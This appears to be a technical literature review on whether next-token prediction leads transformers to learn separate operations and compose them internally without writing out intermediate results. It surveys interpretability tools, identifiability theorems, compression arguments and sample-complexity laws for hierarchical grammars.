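# Does next-token prediction teach a model separate operations that it can compose without intermediate results?

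## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Developers pretrain it to make this prediction over a very large body of text. The people and programs that produced the text were often applying operations, such as adding numbers, recalling who wrote a book, or turning a word into its opposite. An operation is any mapping from an input to an output that can work alone or as one step of a longer computation. Composition means applying one operation to the output of another, g(f(x)), where f(x) is the intermediate result. If f gives the author of a book and g gives a person's birth year, then g(f(x)) is the birth year of the book's author. When the operations recall stored facts, as in this example, researchers call the intermediate result the bridge.

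The hypothesis is that next-token prediction leads a model to learn these operations as separate, reusable parts and to chain them internally, so that it can give the author's birth year without first writing the author's name. Such a model could answer questions that combine steps in ways absent from its training data, whereas a model that had only stored answers could not.

### From the loss to the residual stream

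During training, each prediction costs the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30. The next-token loss is the average of these costs over all T predicted tokens:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Gradient descent then changes the network's weights in small steps that lower L. L has one term per position, and *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) notes that each term has a minimum, which is the uncertainty about the next token that even a perfect predictor would have.

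Many controlled experiments instead use an answer-only loss, which computes the same loss only on the final answer. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that almost any relation (birthplace, employer, sister) could follow the words "the mother of Anna's". The next-token loss trains the model to guess that relation, while the answer-only loss lets the model use the position for other computation, such as identifying the mother.

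A forward pass is one run of the network from input text to next-token probabilities. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the pass first turns each token into a vector, which a stack of layers then updates. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector it reads from, so a layer computes x + attention(x) and then adds the feed-forward output to the result. This running vector is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are activations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that the blocks keep updating, and cites *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021),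 among others, for this description.

A model's fixed number of layers limits one-pass composition, the computation of g(f(x)) in a single forward pass. The model has to compute f(x) early enough to have layers left for g, and leave the result in the residual stream in a form those layers can use. If the model writes f(x) out as text, this limit is looser, because the next pass has f(x) in its input.

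*PatchLens* (2026) divides the tools for looking inside a pass into observational ones, which read activations, and interventional ones, which change them. A probe is an observational tool, a small predictor that researchers train to read some variable from the activations. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) fitted a logistic regression at every layer to predict a hazard label. The logit lens, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) traces to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, needs no new predictor. It sends an intermediate activation through the model's output layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. An intervention changes an activation and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in three runs. They recorded the activations on a normal input,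 recorded them again with one token replaced, then repeated the normal run with a single activation swapped in from the altered one. If the answer changes, that activation affected it. All these tools can miss things, so a single result seldom settles a question.

### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles a claim about representation, a claim about use and a claim about cause.

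Separation is the claim that each hidden part or operation has its own identifiable place in the activations, which the literature often calls "disentangled". A factored representation is a strict form of this, in which every hidden part has its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the claim. It says that transformers trained on next-token prediction tend to learn factored representations even where a less compact one would predict better. Its test networks track several hidden processes in parallel. The task never requires a network to use the result of one operation as the input to another, so success on it doesn't show whether transformers can compose the operations they have separated.

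Sequential use is the claim that the model computes f(x) and then applies g to it within one forward pass. A readable bridge does not guarantee this. *DiscoLoop* (2026) examined a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers twice in one pass. The logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1 for both familiar and held-out questions, but the network composed imperfectly because the second step could not reliably use the bridge in that form.

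Correct answers do not guarantee that a model has composed separate operations. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 could give the birth year of a film's director while the logit lens showed no sign of the director. When the model gave the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the logit lens clearly showed the antonym in intermediate layers. Across tasks, the strength of such traces was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). A model may reach the right answer by a shortcut, a route that skips the intermediate result, such as a memorised association between film and year. It may also get each step right but fail to combine them. The compositionality gap measures this failure as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose single steps it gets right. The gap remains substantial in pretrained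 models.

The causal claim is that the next-token loss leads a model to learn separate operations and use them in sequence. Testing this requires changing the loss while keeping everything else fixed, because inspecting a trained model can't show that the loss was the cause. When Zhang and Chen ran this test, one of their looped transformers answered nearly all questions about unfamiliar bridges under the answer-only loss and none under the next-token loss. Another learned to answer them under both losses but lost part of the ability as next-token training continued.

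The word "alone" in this claim is too strong if taken literally. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and LSTMs (an older, recurrent type of network) to predict tokens in the same synthetic task. The transformers applied functions in new combinations, provided that they wrote out each step. The LSTMs did not, and neither did transformers whose training data held only single functions. Success therefore depends on the architecture and data as well as the training objective. A version worth testing is that an ordinary transformer needs no extra supervision on the separate operations if its training text contains enough examples of them combined.

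### Two senses of "without seeing intermediate results"

"Without intermediate results" can describe either the training data or inference. In the training data, it means that examples of the composite task never show the intermediate result. For instance, a sentence may give 1971 as the birth year of a book's author, but no sentence in that task names the author. At inference, it means that the model answers without writing any steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) calls this implicit reasoning, in contrast to explicit reasoning, where the steps appear as text. Intermediate results can be absent at inference even if they were common in training, since a model trained on thousands of worked solutions may still answer a new question directly.

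Experiments often remove intermediate results from the training text and the model's answers at the same time. In the "step-by-step" format of Ramesh and colleagues, every intermediate output appears in both. Their "direct" format omits these outputs from both, and models did much worse on new combinations. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, likewise found that removing the written steps from a small operator task roughly halved accuracy on an unseen pair of operators. Neither comparison shows whether performance fell because the models weren't trained on intermediate results or because they couldn't write them out when answering.

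Theoretical work on what prediction can recover, and how much text that takes, concerns intermediate results that are absent from the training data, since the hidden variables never appear as tokens. Experiments with networks that must separate hidden processes do too. Work on composed functions tests absence from the training data, absence from the model's output, or both, depending on the format. Studies of stored facts, including those that vary the loss or the architecture, usually test both. In Zhang and Chen's corpus, for example, a two-step sentence describes its bridge without naming it, and the model must give the answer as the next token. The bridge is named elsewhere in the corpus, as the answer to a single-step fact. With pretrained language models, researchers can control what the model writes at inference but seldom know everything its training text stated.

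### Ten operations on ten symbols

A small example shows what a model would have to store. Suppose there are ten operations, A to J, each of which reorders the digits 0 to 9 in some arbitrary way, and that A sends 3 to 8 and B sends 8 to 1. Ten operations on ten digits give 100 single-step entries, such as "A, 3: 8". The 100 ordered pairs of operations, including each operation followed by itself, give 1,000 two-step entries on the same ten digits. One of these is "A then B, 3: 1", which leaves out the intermediate 8. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) used an earlier version of this setup in *Memorize or generalize?*, with eight lookup tables and their 64 pairings.

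A memoriser treats "A then B" as one more name with its own table, so it stores 1,100 entries to cover every case. A composer stores the 100 single-step entries and a rule for using the output of one lookup as the input to the next. If the network can run the same layers twice, one table serves both steps. An ordinary transformer does the first lookup in early layers and the second in later layers, which have their own weights, so it needs a second copy of the table, for a total of 200 entries. Wang and colleagues count stored facts the same way. Their memorising circuit holds all single facts and all trained composites, while their composing circuit never needs more than twice the number of single facts.

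All three designs can fit the training data perfectly. They differ on questions that the experimenter has kept out of it.

| | Memoriser | Composer with two tables | Composer with one shared table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries for the full world | 1,100 | 200 | 100 |
| Held-out pairing | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Held-out bridge | fails | fails | succeeds |

A held-out pairing is a composition whose operations the model has practised, but never together. Suppose the training data covers 80 of the 100 pairs, chosen so that every operation still appears both first and second. The other 20 pairs supply 200 test questions, and the memoriser can only guess at these because it has no entry for any of them. Either composer has had the training it needs to answer them, because the second operation in each held-out pair has followed other operations often enough for the composer to learn its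 second-step table. Gray's operator task follows this design, with seven operators and 48 of the 49 pairs in training.

A held-out bridge is a harder test. Training keeps all 100 pairs of operations but omits every composite whose intermediate digit is 8. Because each operation reorders the digits, exactly one input per pair passes through 8, so 100 composites are left out. Training still includes the single-step fact that B sends 8 to 1. A composer with two tables stores this fact in its early layers. No training composite required it in the later layers, so the model never learned it there and fails on "A then B, 3", which passes through 8. A composer that uses one shared table for both steps does not have this problem.

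Wang and colleagues explain their results along these lines. After very long training, their transformers answered new composites of facts that had already appeared in other composites, but never composites of facts they had seen only individually. Success on held-out pairings therefore rules out the pure memoriser, but it does not show that a model can apply an operation to any value it knows. Wang and colleagues held out individual facts, whereas Zhang and Chen held out entire bridges, so no entity in half of their world occurs in any training composite.

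### Why expect separation, and why not

The main argument for expecting a composer is economy. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) even defines compositionality as a compression ratio: a representation is compositional if it expresses a great deal and still has a short description as a simple function of parts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total cost of a predictor p as

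cost(p) = L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the predictor's own description, N the number of examples and D(p) the average number of bits it wastes per example. With 80 pairs in training, both the memoriser and the composer bring the waste to zero, but the memoriser holds 900 entries and the two-table composer 200. With only 30 composites in the text the advantage all but vanishes. The memoriser then holds 130 entries, and the composer nearly as many, since its second table fills up only with what those composites use, and it has the chaining rule to pay for besides.

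*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) connects this kind of economy to next-token training. If a learner predicts each new item before seeing it, its losses add up to the length of a code for the data, and learners that find a simple rule early get short codes. This argument concerns the rules a model infers from its prompt, so it bears only indirectly on how the weights store operations.

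The economy argument has a gap, because the next-token loss contains only the N · D(p) part, which penalises bad predictions but not stored entries. Any pressure towards a short description has to come from somewhere else. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the tendencies of the optimiser and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and stronger weight decay did make their networks generalise sooner. This is good evidence that training favours composition under some conditions, but weaker evidence that the loss is responsible.

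The case against expecting separation starts from the same gap in what the loss scores. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of statistical accounts of generalisation, considers a model that has perfectly learned strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by equally many b's. The prompt "abaa" has probability zero in the training distribution, so the loss is the same however the model continues it. The continuation is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data distribution does not determine it. The same is true of held-out pairings, because the memoriser and the composer have the same loss on every training sentence.

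Ties of this kind occur in practice. Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 small recurrent networks on their tables, with the same architecture, data and loss. Most mastered the training examples, but only about 2% exceeded 80% accuracy on withheld inputs to familiar pairings, which is an easier test than an unseen pairing. The difference seems to have come from minor chance factors such as the order of the examples. The 2% figure is weak evidence about modern transformers, but the experiment shows that many networks can fit their training data closely without learning to compose.

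A preference for economical solutions can also lead a model to the wrong one. Marty and colleagues built an image task in which the shape of a digit determines the label, its colour gives a simple but unreliable hint, and small watermarks give a strong hint that takes a lot of memorising. Their theory predicts that a learner will rely on colour when it has little data, on shape when more data justifies the added complexity, and possibly on the watermarks when it has more data still. The networks they trained behaved as predicted. For composition, though, the amount of data may matter less than the ratio of composites to single facts. When Wang and colleagues enlarged their training set but kept this ratio constant, generalisation came no sooner relative to the fit on the training data. It did come sooner when they raised the ratio.

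## What next-token prediction can determine about hidden structure

A model with unlimited training text and the lowest possible next-token loss would give every next token exactly its probability in the training distribution. A hidden part of the process behind the text is identifiable if every process that yields this distribution has the same hidden part. Most theorems allow harmless differences, such as different names for the same hidden values, and call the part identifiable "up to" relabelling. If two processes differ by more than that but yield the same distribution, neither more data nor a better optimiser can determine which one produced the text.

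### Relabelling the intermediate result

Take five books by five different authors, and a text that gives only the birth year of each book's author. The real process applies f, from book to author, and then g, from author to year. Let h be any one-to-one reshuffling of the five authors. Replace f with h(f(x)), which assigns each book to the reshuffled author, and let the second step undo the reshuffling before it looks up the year. The composite stays the same:

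g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

Five symbols can be assigned to five authors in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so 120 pairs of operations fit the text equally well. If the five authors were born in different years, each symbol could equally well stand for the year instead of the author, and the text isn't even enough to tell that there were two steps. If two authors were born in the same year, four symbols would be enough.

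Other second steps remove some of this freedom. If the text also gives the authors' nationalities and birthplaces, two books need different intermediate values whenever their authors differ in any of these respects. Enough different second steps determine which books could share an intermediate value, but not what that value is called.

The same holds for the ten operations on ten digits. Suppose a composer with two tables has learned all 100 pairs using ten intermediate symbols. Every first-step table has to work with every second-step table, so the same relabelling of the symbols must apply to all the pairs, but any of the 10! = 3,628,800 relabellings works. If the composer instead uses one table for both steps, a relabelling h requires its entry for A to be h(A(x)) when A comes first and A(h⁻¹(x)) when A comes second, so these must be equal for all ten operations. If the operations are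 arbitrary reorderings of the digits, almost certainly only the h that changes nothing satisfies this. Composite data can therefore determine the intermediate digits for a network that has to reuse its table, but not for an ordinary transformer, which has separate tables.

### What single-step data add

Single-step sentences supply the missing names. If the text also contains "the author of *Orlando* is Virginia Woolf" and "Virginia Woolf was born in 1882", and matching sentences for the other four books, then only one of the 120 pairs fits all the sentences. f and g are then identifiable as mappings from named inputs to named outputs.

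Next-token prediction does not determine how the model represents the author internally. The loss scores the name the model outputs on a single-step sentence and the year it outputs on a composite, but no term compares the output "Woolf" with the activation halfway through a composite. The model can therefore answer single-step questions with the real f and g, but answer composites through a different code, h(f(x)), that only its later layers can read. This takes little extra capacity in an ordinary transformer, because its later layers need their own copy of the second-step table anyway.

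A model that uses a private code will fail on held-out pairings of operations unless its code for a given digit, such as 8, is the same whichever operation produced the digit and whichever comes next. Even a consistent code does not help with a held-out bridge, because the later layers were never trained to use that bridge's code. The logit lens can miss private codes, since they need not match the model's output vocabulary. The correct answers that Khandelwal and Pavlick found without a visible bridge could therefore come from a private code instead of a shortcut.

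A function may split into simple parts in many ways. In *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) ask whether the architecture, the optimiser or the data determines which split a network learns, and they list this as an open problem. In one experiment on composing learned functions, a network learned a split that its designers did not expect.

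### Concepts in the final layer

The most direct theorem about next-token prediction comes from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that hidden discrete concepts c, such as topic, language or gender, generate both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) · p(y | c) · p(c), summed over all joint settings of the concepts

The concepts may influence one another in any acyclic pattern, but the context is related to the next token only through them. The model turns the context into a final-layer vector r(x), gives each token an output vector u(y), and applies a softmax to the products r(x)·u(y) to get each token's probability. Liu and colleagues also assume that training has made these probabilities match the true ones.

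Their derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which for any setting c gives

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

They average this over the concepts that token y suggests and subtract the same equation for a reference token, which removes the softmax's denominator. That leaves one linear equation in r(x) for each token. If enough tokens have output vectors that point in different directions (the diversity condition), the equations have a unique solution:

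r(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracket lists the log probability of every joint setting of the concepts, and A and b do not depend on the context. The error in the approximation comes from the last term of Bayes' rule. It approaches zero as the context and next token together leave less and less doubt about the concepts. This assumes that the tokens used in the equations suggest nearly the same concepts when seen without context, and that swapping one for another barely changes the log probabilities of the concepts in context. The first assumption keeps the differences between tokens small, but Liu and colleagues build A from those differences, so an error that is small in absolute terms may not be small relative to the signal.

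The remaining ambiguity is the unknown matrix A, which mixes the concepts. Nobody could undo this mixing in general, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰, or about a million, joint settings, while r(x) typically has a few thousand coordinates. Liu and colleagues leave methods for unmixing to future work, but they derive that if two contexts differ in only one concept, the difference between their vectors depends only on that concept. This explains why linear probes can read it. The theorem does not imply that the directions for different concepts are orthogonal, so it supports a weaker claim than Shai and colleagues' claim of factored representations.

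The theorem also has little to do with intermediate results. Under the diversity condition, the next-token probabilities completely determine the final-layer vector, r(x). When the next token is a birth year, two books by different authors born in the same year must therefore have the same r(x). A model may well represent the author in an earlier layer, but the theorem covers only the final one.

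The experiments are consistent with the theory but are not a strong test of it. In simulations with random networks of binary concepts, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. Liu and colleagues also studied 27 contrasts, such as male and female or English and French, in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. They compared the direction between the two sides of each contrast with the weights of a classifier for it. Each classifier aligned mainly with its own contrast, even when they computed the directions and the classifiers from separate halves of the data. These contrasts involve simple attributes of words, and none is the result of an operation. Liu and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the remaining uncertainty about the concepts. It was 0.75 on a scale where the theorem requires a value near 0, though they present it as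 a conservative proxy rather than a measurement of the true quantity.

### Hidden states that the loss does not check

If the final layer needs to hold only what predicts the next token, a model might predict perfectly and still have hidden states that are useless for further computation. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, shows when this can happen. Hong calls a summary T of the text so far predictive sufficient if the next-token probabilities depend on the text only through T. Next-token loss enforces this property. If a model merges two histories with different next-token probabilities, its loss increases, and no later layer can undo the merger. The model can drop any other distinction without increasing the loss.

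Hong then asks whether one can also recover how T changes from one position to the next. Suppose the next value is T′ = F·T plus noise, where F is a matrix. Using least squares to predict each summary from the one before it recovers F, but only up to an invertible change of coordinates G. If every hidden state z becomes Gz and the output matrix U becomes UG⁻¹, each token keeps its probability, because UG⁻¹Gz = Uz. The matrix F becomes GFG⁻¹, which fits equally well. This is the same relabelling argument as before, with the matrix G in place of the reshuffling h. The fit uses a second loss, the error in predicting the next hidden state, which ordinary language-model training does not include.

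A low next-state loss does not guarantee a low next-token loss, or the reverse. If the hidden state is the same constant for every text, predicting the next state is trivial, but the model can do no better than predict tokens by their overall frequency. Hong constructs an example of the reverse, in which the hidden state has two blocks, T and s. The output matrix uses only T, and the token predictions are perfect, while s takes a random step of average squared size ρ at each position. If the model then runs forward on its own hidden states without new text, its best prediction is that s does not change, and the mean squared error in s grows to Hρ after H steps.

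The construction shows that the next-token loss leaves part of the state, s, unchecked, but this alone does not produce a wrong answer, because the output ignores s and errors in s never spread to T. Those errors matter only when a later operation has to read s. For example, an author's identity could play the role of s if the next token is a birth year and a further internal step needs the author's nationality. Liu and colleagues' diversity condition excludes blocks like s from the final layer, since output vectors that all ignore s cannot span the whole space, but it does not exclude them from earlier layers. Hong's argument concerns models that feed hidden states back into themselves, so it applies to the successive layers of an ordinary transformer only by analogy. The looped network in *DiscoLoop* had a related problem with the form of its bridge, and experiments that change the loss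 or the architecture address it.

### Reusable modules and new combinations

The results so far concern what a model encodes. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask when text can reveal the operations themselves, and when that is enough to combine them in new ways. In their account, a problem statement leads to a hierarchy of hidden choices, which produce a written solution. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another, and others select a routing mechanism, which determines which earlier results a skill receives.

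They prove that the choices and the links between them are identifiable, up to relabelling, under a list of eight conditions. Two of these do much of the work:

- Each choice needs at least one observed cue that bears on no other choice and has more possible values than the choice has.
- Different choices must have different visible consequences. After 2(x + 3) = 14, the line x + 3 = 7 reveals that the writer divided first, while 2x + 6 = 14 reveals that the writer expanded the bracket.

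The second condition serves the same purpose as the extra questions about nationality and birthplace in the book example. Kong and colleagues' setting is easier, though, because the written solutions include the output of the module the writer chose, even if they don't identify the module.

Identifying the modules does not guarantee that they will work together on a new problem. For that, Kong and colleagues add a condition called local witnesses, which requires every local combination of choices in the new problem to have occurred somewhere in training, though the whole arrangement may be new. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two modules that have never occurred together under a shared higher-level choice. Whether it covers a held-out pairing of A and B depends on what counts as a local combination. The pairing can qualify if A and B are connected only through a digit that training has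 shown on both sides, but not if "A then B" is itself the local combination.

Kong and colleagues also argue that next-token training on demonstrations may leave the modules entangled. Data with only one standard solution per problem can't show whether other solutions are valid, and the missing solutions may be the ones that would separate the modules. As a remedy, they propose reinforcement learning, which samples varied solutions and rewards those with correct answers. But the problem they describe comes from missing data, and next-token training on more varied solutions would avoid it, so their argument does not show that the next-token loss is at fault.

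Experiments on string transformations suggest that practice on single steps improves a model's ability to combine them much less than practice on combinations does. A model trained on written three-step solutions solved 4.8% of unseen four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single steps raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%. The models wrote out their reasoning throughout, so these figures measure composition with written intermediate steps.

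An earlier theorem reaches a stronger conclusion by assuming more. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan et al., 2023) studies outputs of the form C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)), where each φ turns one known input into a part and C combines the parts. Its main example is an image of two small shapes, each with its own position, size and colour. The learner receives each shape's properties and already knows C, the rule for laying one shape over the other, so it has to learn only the φ's.

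Under these assumptions, a model that matches the training images will also match every new combination, provided that the training images include every value of each part and together reveal all of its details. If one shape always hides the same corner of the other, no learner can reconstruct that corner. The theorem also requires smooth functions and one training point at which the model's parts are already correct. The last requirement removes an ambiguity. If C adds the parts, for example, one could add a constant to the first and subtract it from the second without changing any image.

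Knowing C made a large difference when Wiedemer and colleagues trained models on images in which one shape varied while the other kept a standard form. A network without C built in had an R² of 0.95 on images of the training kind but −0.50 on the full set of combinations, which is worse than always predicting the average image. A network with C built in scored 0.96 on the training kind and 0.95 on the full set. When the training images instead sampled combinations at random, both networks did well on the full set. A language model isn't given C, so it has to learn from text both the operations and how the output of one becomes the input of the next. The images also differ from composed operations in that their parts sit side by side instead of feeding into one another.

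### Universal learners that write their steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that, given a suitable dataset, even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. This seems to settle the question in favour of next-token prediction. A linear predictor only adds up weighted inputs and picks the highest-scoring token, so the result does not depend on a powerful architecture.

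For example, a linear predictor can't directly compute whether exactly one of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1. But it can first output a token a that is 1 when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, and then output the answer, which is 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 1. Any efficient program can be broken down into a chain of such threshold steps, and Malach's dataset includes the result of each step as a token. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) uses the same construction.

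During training, the predictor is given the correct earlier tokens at every position, so a chain of T tokens splits into T easy problems. If the predictor learns each with an error rate of at most ε/T, the whole chain is correct with probability at least 1 − ε. In one of Malach's experiments, a network without attention trained on text that spelled out the multiplication algorithm and learned to multiply four-digit numbers with 96.9% accuracy.

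The dataset therefore contains the intermediate results that this report's question excludes, and the predictor writes them again when it answers, performing one step per forward pass. The theorem shows how much next-token prediction can achieve when the text includes the computation, but not whether a model can infer a hidden step or carry out two steps in one pass. Malach states that no equivalent theorem holds for inputs and final answers alone. An example is learning whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. Variants of gradient descent need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to learn this from answers alone, whereas a linear predictor can learn it efficiently if the text includes about log n intermediate tokens.

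Danhofer and colleagues restate the universality result in terms of operations: a learner can acquire any efficient function if it has training data for each simple function in one of that function's decompositions. For learners without such data, they cite a 1986 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from its inputs and outputs. They conjecture that ordinary text contains enough intermediate results to overcome this difficulty, and that predicting one token at a time encourages a model to build complex outputs from simpler parts. The 1986 result concerns the worst case, and many structured functions are easy to learn from answers alone. A two-step lookup is certainly learnable, if only by memorising it. Whether a learner finds the hidden step before it has seen nearly every composite depends on sample size, which identifiability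 does not take into account.

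## How much data it takes to discover hidden structure from tokens

A learner may need more text than it will ever get to discover a hidden part of the process that produced the text, even if unlimited text would be enough to determine it. In a finite sample, a real difference between two hidden values can look like chance. The sample size needed depends mainly on how far the hidden value is from the tokens the model is trained to predict. Theorists have worked out this relationship for artificial grammars and composed lookup tables.

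### A grammar with random rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that builds each sentence as a tree. The tree starts with one hidden symbol, the root. A rule replaces the root with a tuple of s symbols from the level below, further rules replace each of those, and after L rounds the result is a sentence of s^L tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. The rules are random but the same for every sentence in a dataset. No two symbols can produce the same tuple, so every grammatical tuple has exactly one possible parent.

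When v = 8, m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, each sentence has 32 tokens, with four levels of hidden symbols between the tokens and the root. The grammar has 32 rules at each of its five levels, 160 in all, yet it can generate 8 × 4³¹ sentences, about 4 × 10¹⁹. A learner that finds the rules can therefore handle an enormous number of sentences it has never seen.

The pairs that one hidden symbol can produce are synonyms. Suppose the hidden symbol Q can become (3, 7) or (5, 2). The grammar chooses between them regardless of the rest of the sentence, so both pairs have the same neighbours in the same proportions. If a 6 follows (3, 7) 30% of the time, it also follows (5, 2) 30% of the time. A pair produced by a different hidden symbol will usually have different neighbours. A learner can therefore group the pairs by their neighbours, treat each group as one hidden symbol, and repeat the procedure on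 the shorter sequence of hidden symbols. It finds the groups but not their names, which is the same relabelling ambiguity as before. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) compares this grouping to word2vec, an early method that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

### What each unresolved rule costs

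The learner has to estimate these frequencies from P training sentences. It can use the correlation between a tuple and a token elsewhere in the sentence, which is the difference between their joint frequency and the frequency expected by chance. Each rule on the path between them through the tree adds a random choice among m options, which divides the squared correlation by about m. The squared sampling error is proportional to 1/P, so detecting the correlation takes about m times as many sentences for each additional rule on the path.

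For a symbol at level 1, the path to the nearest useful token passes through three rules. One turned the symbol into the pair that the learner sees, one produced the symbol and its sibling from their parent, and one turned the sibling into visible tokens. Discovering the symbol takes about v·m³ sentences. To find a symbol at level l, a learner that already knows the lower levels can start from a pair of symbols at level l − 1, but it still correlates them with a token at the bottom of the tree. The path from the sibling down to that token has l rules, so the full path has l + 2 rules.

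Favero and colleagues derive the same count from the two sizes. The squared correlation is about 1/(v³·m^(l+3)), and the squared sampling error is about 1/(v²·m·P). They are equal when

P ≈ v·m^(l+2)

With v = 8 and m = 4, this gives about 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 sentences for levels 1 to 4, ignoring constants. The number of sentences needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree but only polynomially with sentence length. In this example, doubling the sentence length quadruples it.

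Favero and colleagues tested the law with diffusion models, which learn to restore tokens that random noise has altered. The models learned the lowest rules first, so those trained on moderate amounts of data produced sentences that were correct locally but not as a whole. In two-level grammars, the number of training sentences a model needed for half of its output to obey the top-level rules grew roughly as m³, as the law predicts. The amount of data needed by a simple clustering algorithm that used only correlations grew at the same rate.

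### Which losses the law covers

The law does not hold for every way of predicting tokens. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict only the last token of each sentence, and derived a steeper data requirement of about v·m^(2l+1). A pair far to the left has no target token nearby, so the learner must infer the pair's parent from its correlation with the last token. The path between them goes up l rules, through one at their common ancestor, and down another l, for 2l + 1 in total.

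Some architectures can learn the hidden structure from less data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. A convolutional network can learn to group pairs close to the last token, where the signal is strongest, and reuse the grouping everywhere else. Its loss followed the gentler law, v·m^(l+2), while the transformer's followed the steeper one. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position matched the convolutional networks at first, then slowed to the transformer's rate, so the shared weights seem to explain the advantage. However, the transformers were simpler than those in language models because they had no feed-forward blocks.

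The table applies both laws to the example grammar, together with a third law for networks that predict their own hidden symbols.

| Hidden level | Masked or noised tokens | Last token only, transformer | Own hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 3 | 8,192 | 131,072 | 512 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 2,097,152 | 512 |

None of these experiments used the ordinary next-token loss. That loss probably behaves more like masked prediction than last-token prediction, because it has targets throughout the sentence. But a model trained with it can't use later tokens to predict earlier ones, and the exponent remains uncertain without a direct test.

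The laws also describe only when a correlation becomes detectable. Cagnetta and Wyart state that they have no proof linking this to what gradient descent learns in deep networks. Their evidence is that the loss falls in steps near the predicted sample sizes, and that convolutional networks trained on that many samples start to treat synonyms alike while still distinguishing different hidden symbols.

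Their test on real text supports part of this account. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between two characters falls with their distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). Since sampling error falls with the amount of data P as P^(−1/2), the data needed to use a context of t characters should grow as t^2.8, or about sevenfold for each doubling of t. The losses of transformers trained with different context lengths fitted this prediction, and a test on Wikipedia articles also supported it. These results show that limited data restrict how much context a model can use, but not that the models discovered hidden symbols in the plays.

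### Predicting hidden symbols instead of tokens

Higher levels take more data to learn under token prediction because the learner always predicts tokens, which are at the bottom of the tree. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies learners that predict their own latents, the hidden representations they have already built. Once such a learner has found the level-1 symbols, it predicts those instead of tokens, so the path again has three rules. Each level then takes about v·m³ sentences to learn, and the same sentences can be used for every level.

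Their algorithm counts how often each symbol appears in a tuple's "cousin", another tuple with the same grandparent but a different parent. It sorts the tuples into v groups according to these frequencies, replaces each tuple with its group's label, and starts again one level up. They prove that about v·m³ sentences, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for it to recover every hidden level below the root. The theorem assumes that:

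- all grammatical tuples at a level are about equally common;
- the cousin frequencies of any two parent symbols differ by at least an amount of order 1/m;
- the grammar forbids some fixed share of possible tuples, since otherwise the tokens would have no correlations;
- the grouping step tolerates small errors.

The first two assumptions give the exponent. Each tuple occurs about P/(vm) times, so the sampling error in its frequencies is about √(vm/P). This error drops below 1/m once P exceeds v·m³. The root still cannot be inferred, because all roots are equally likely and there are no symbols outside the tree that could indicate which top-level tuples come from the same root.

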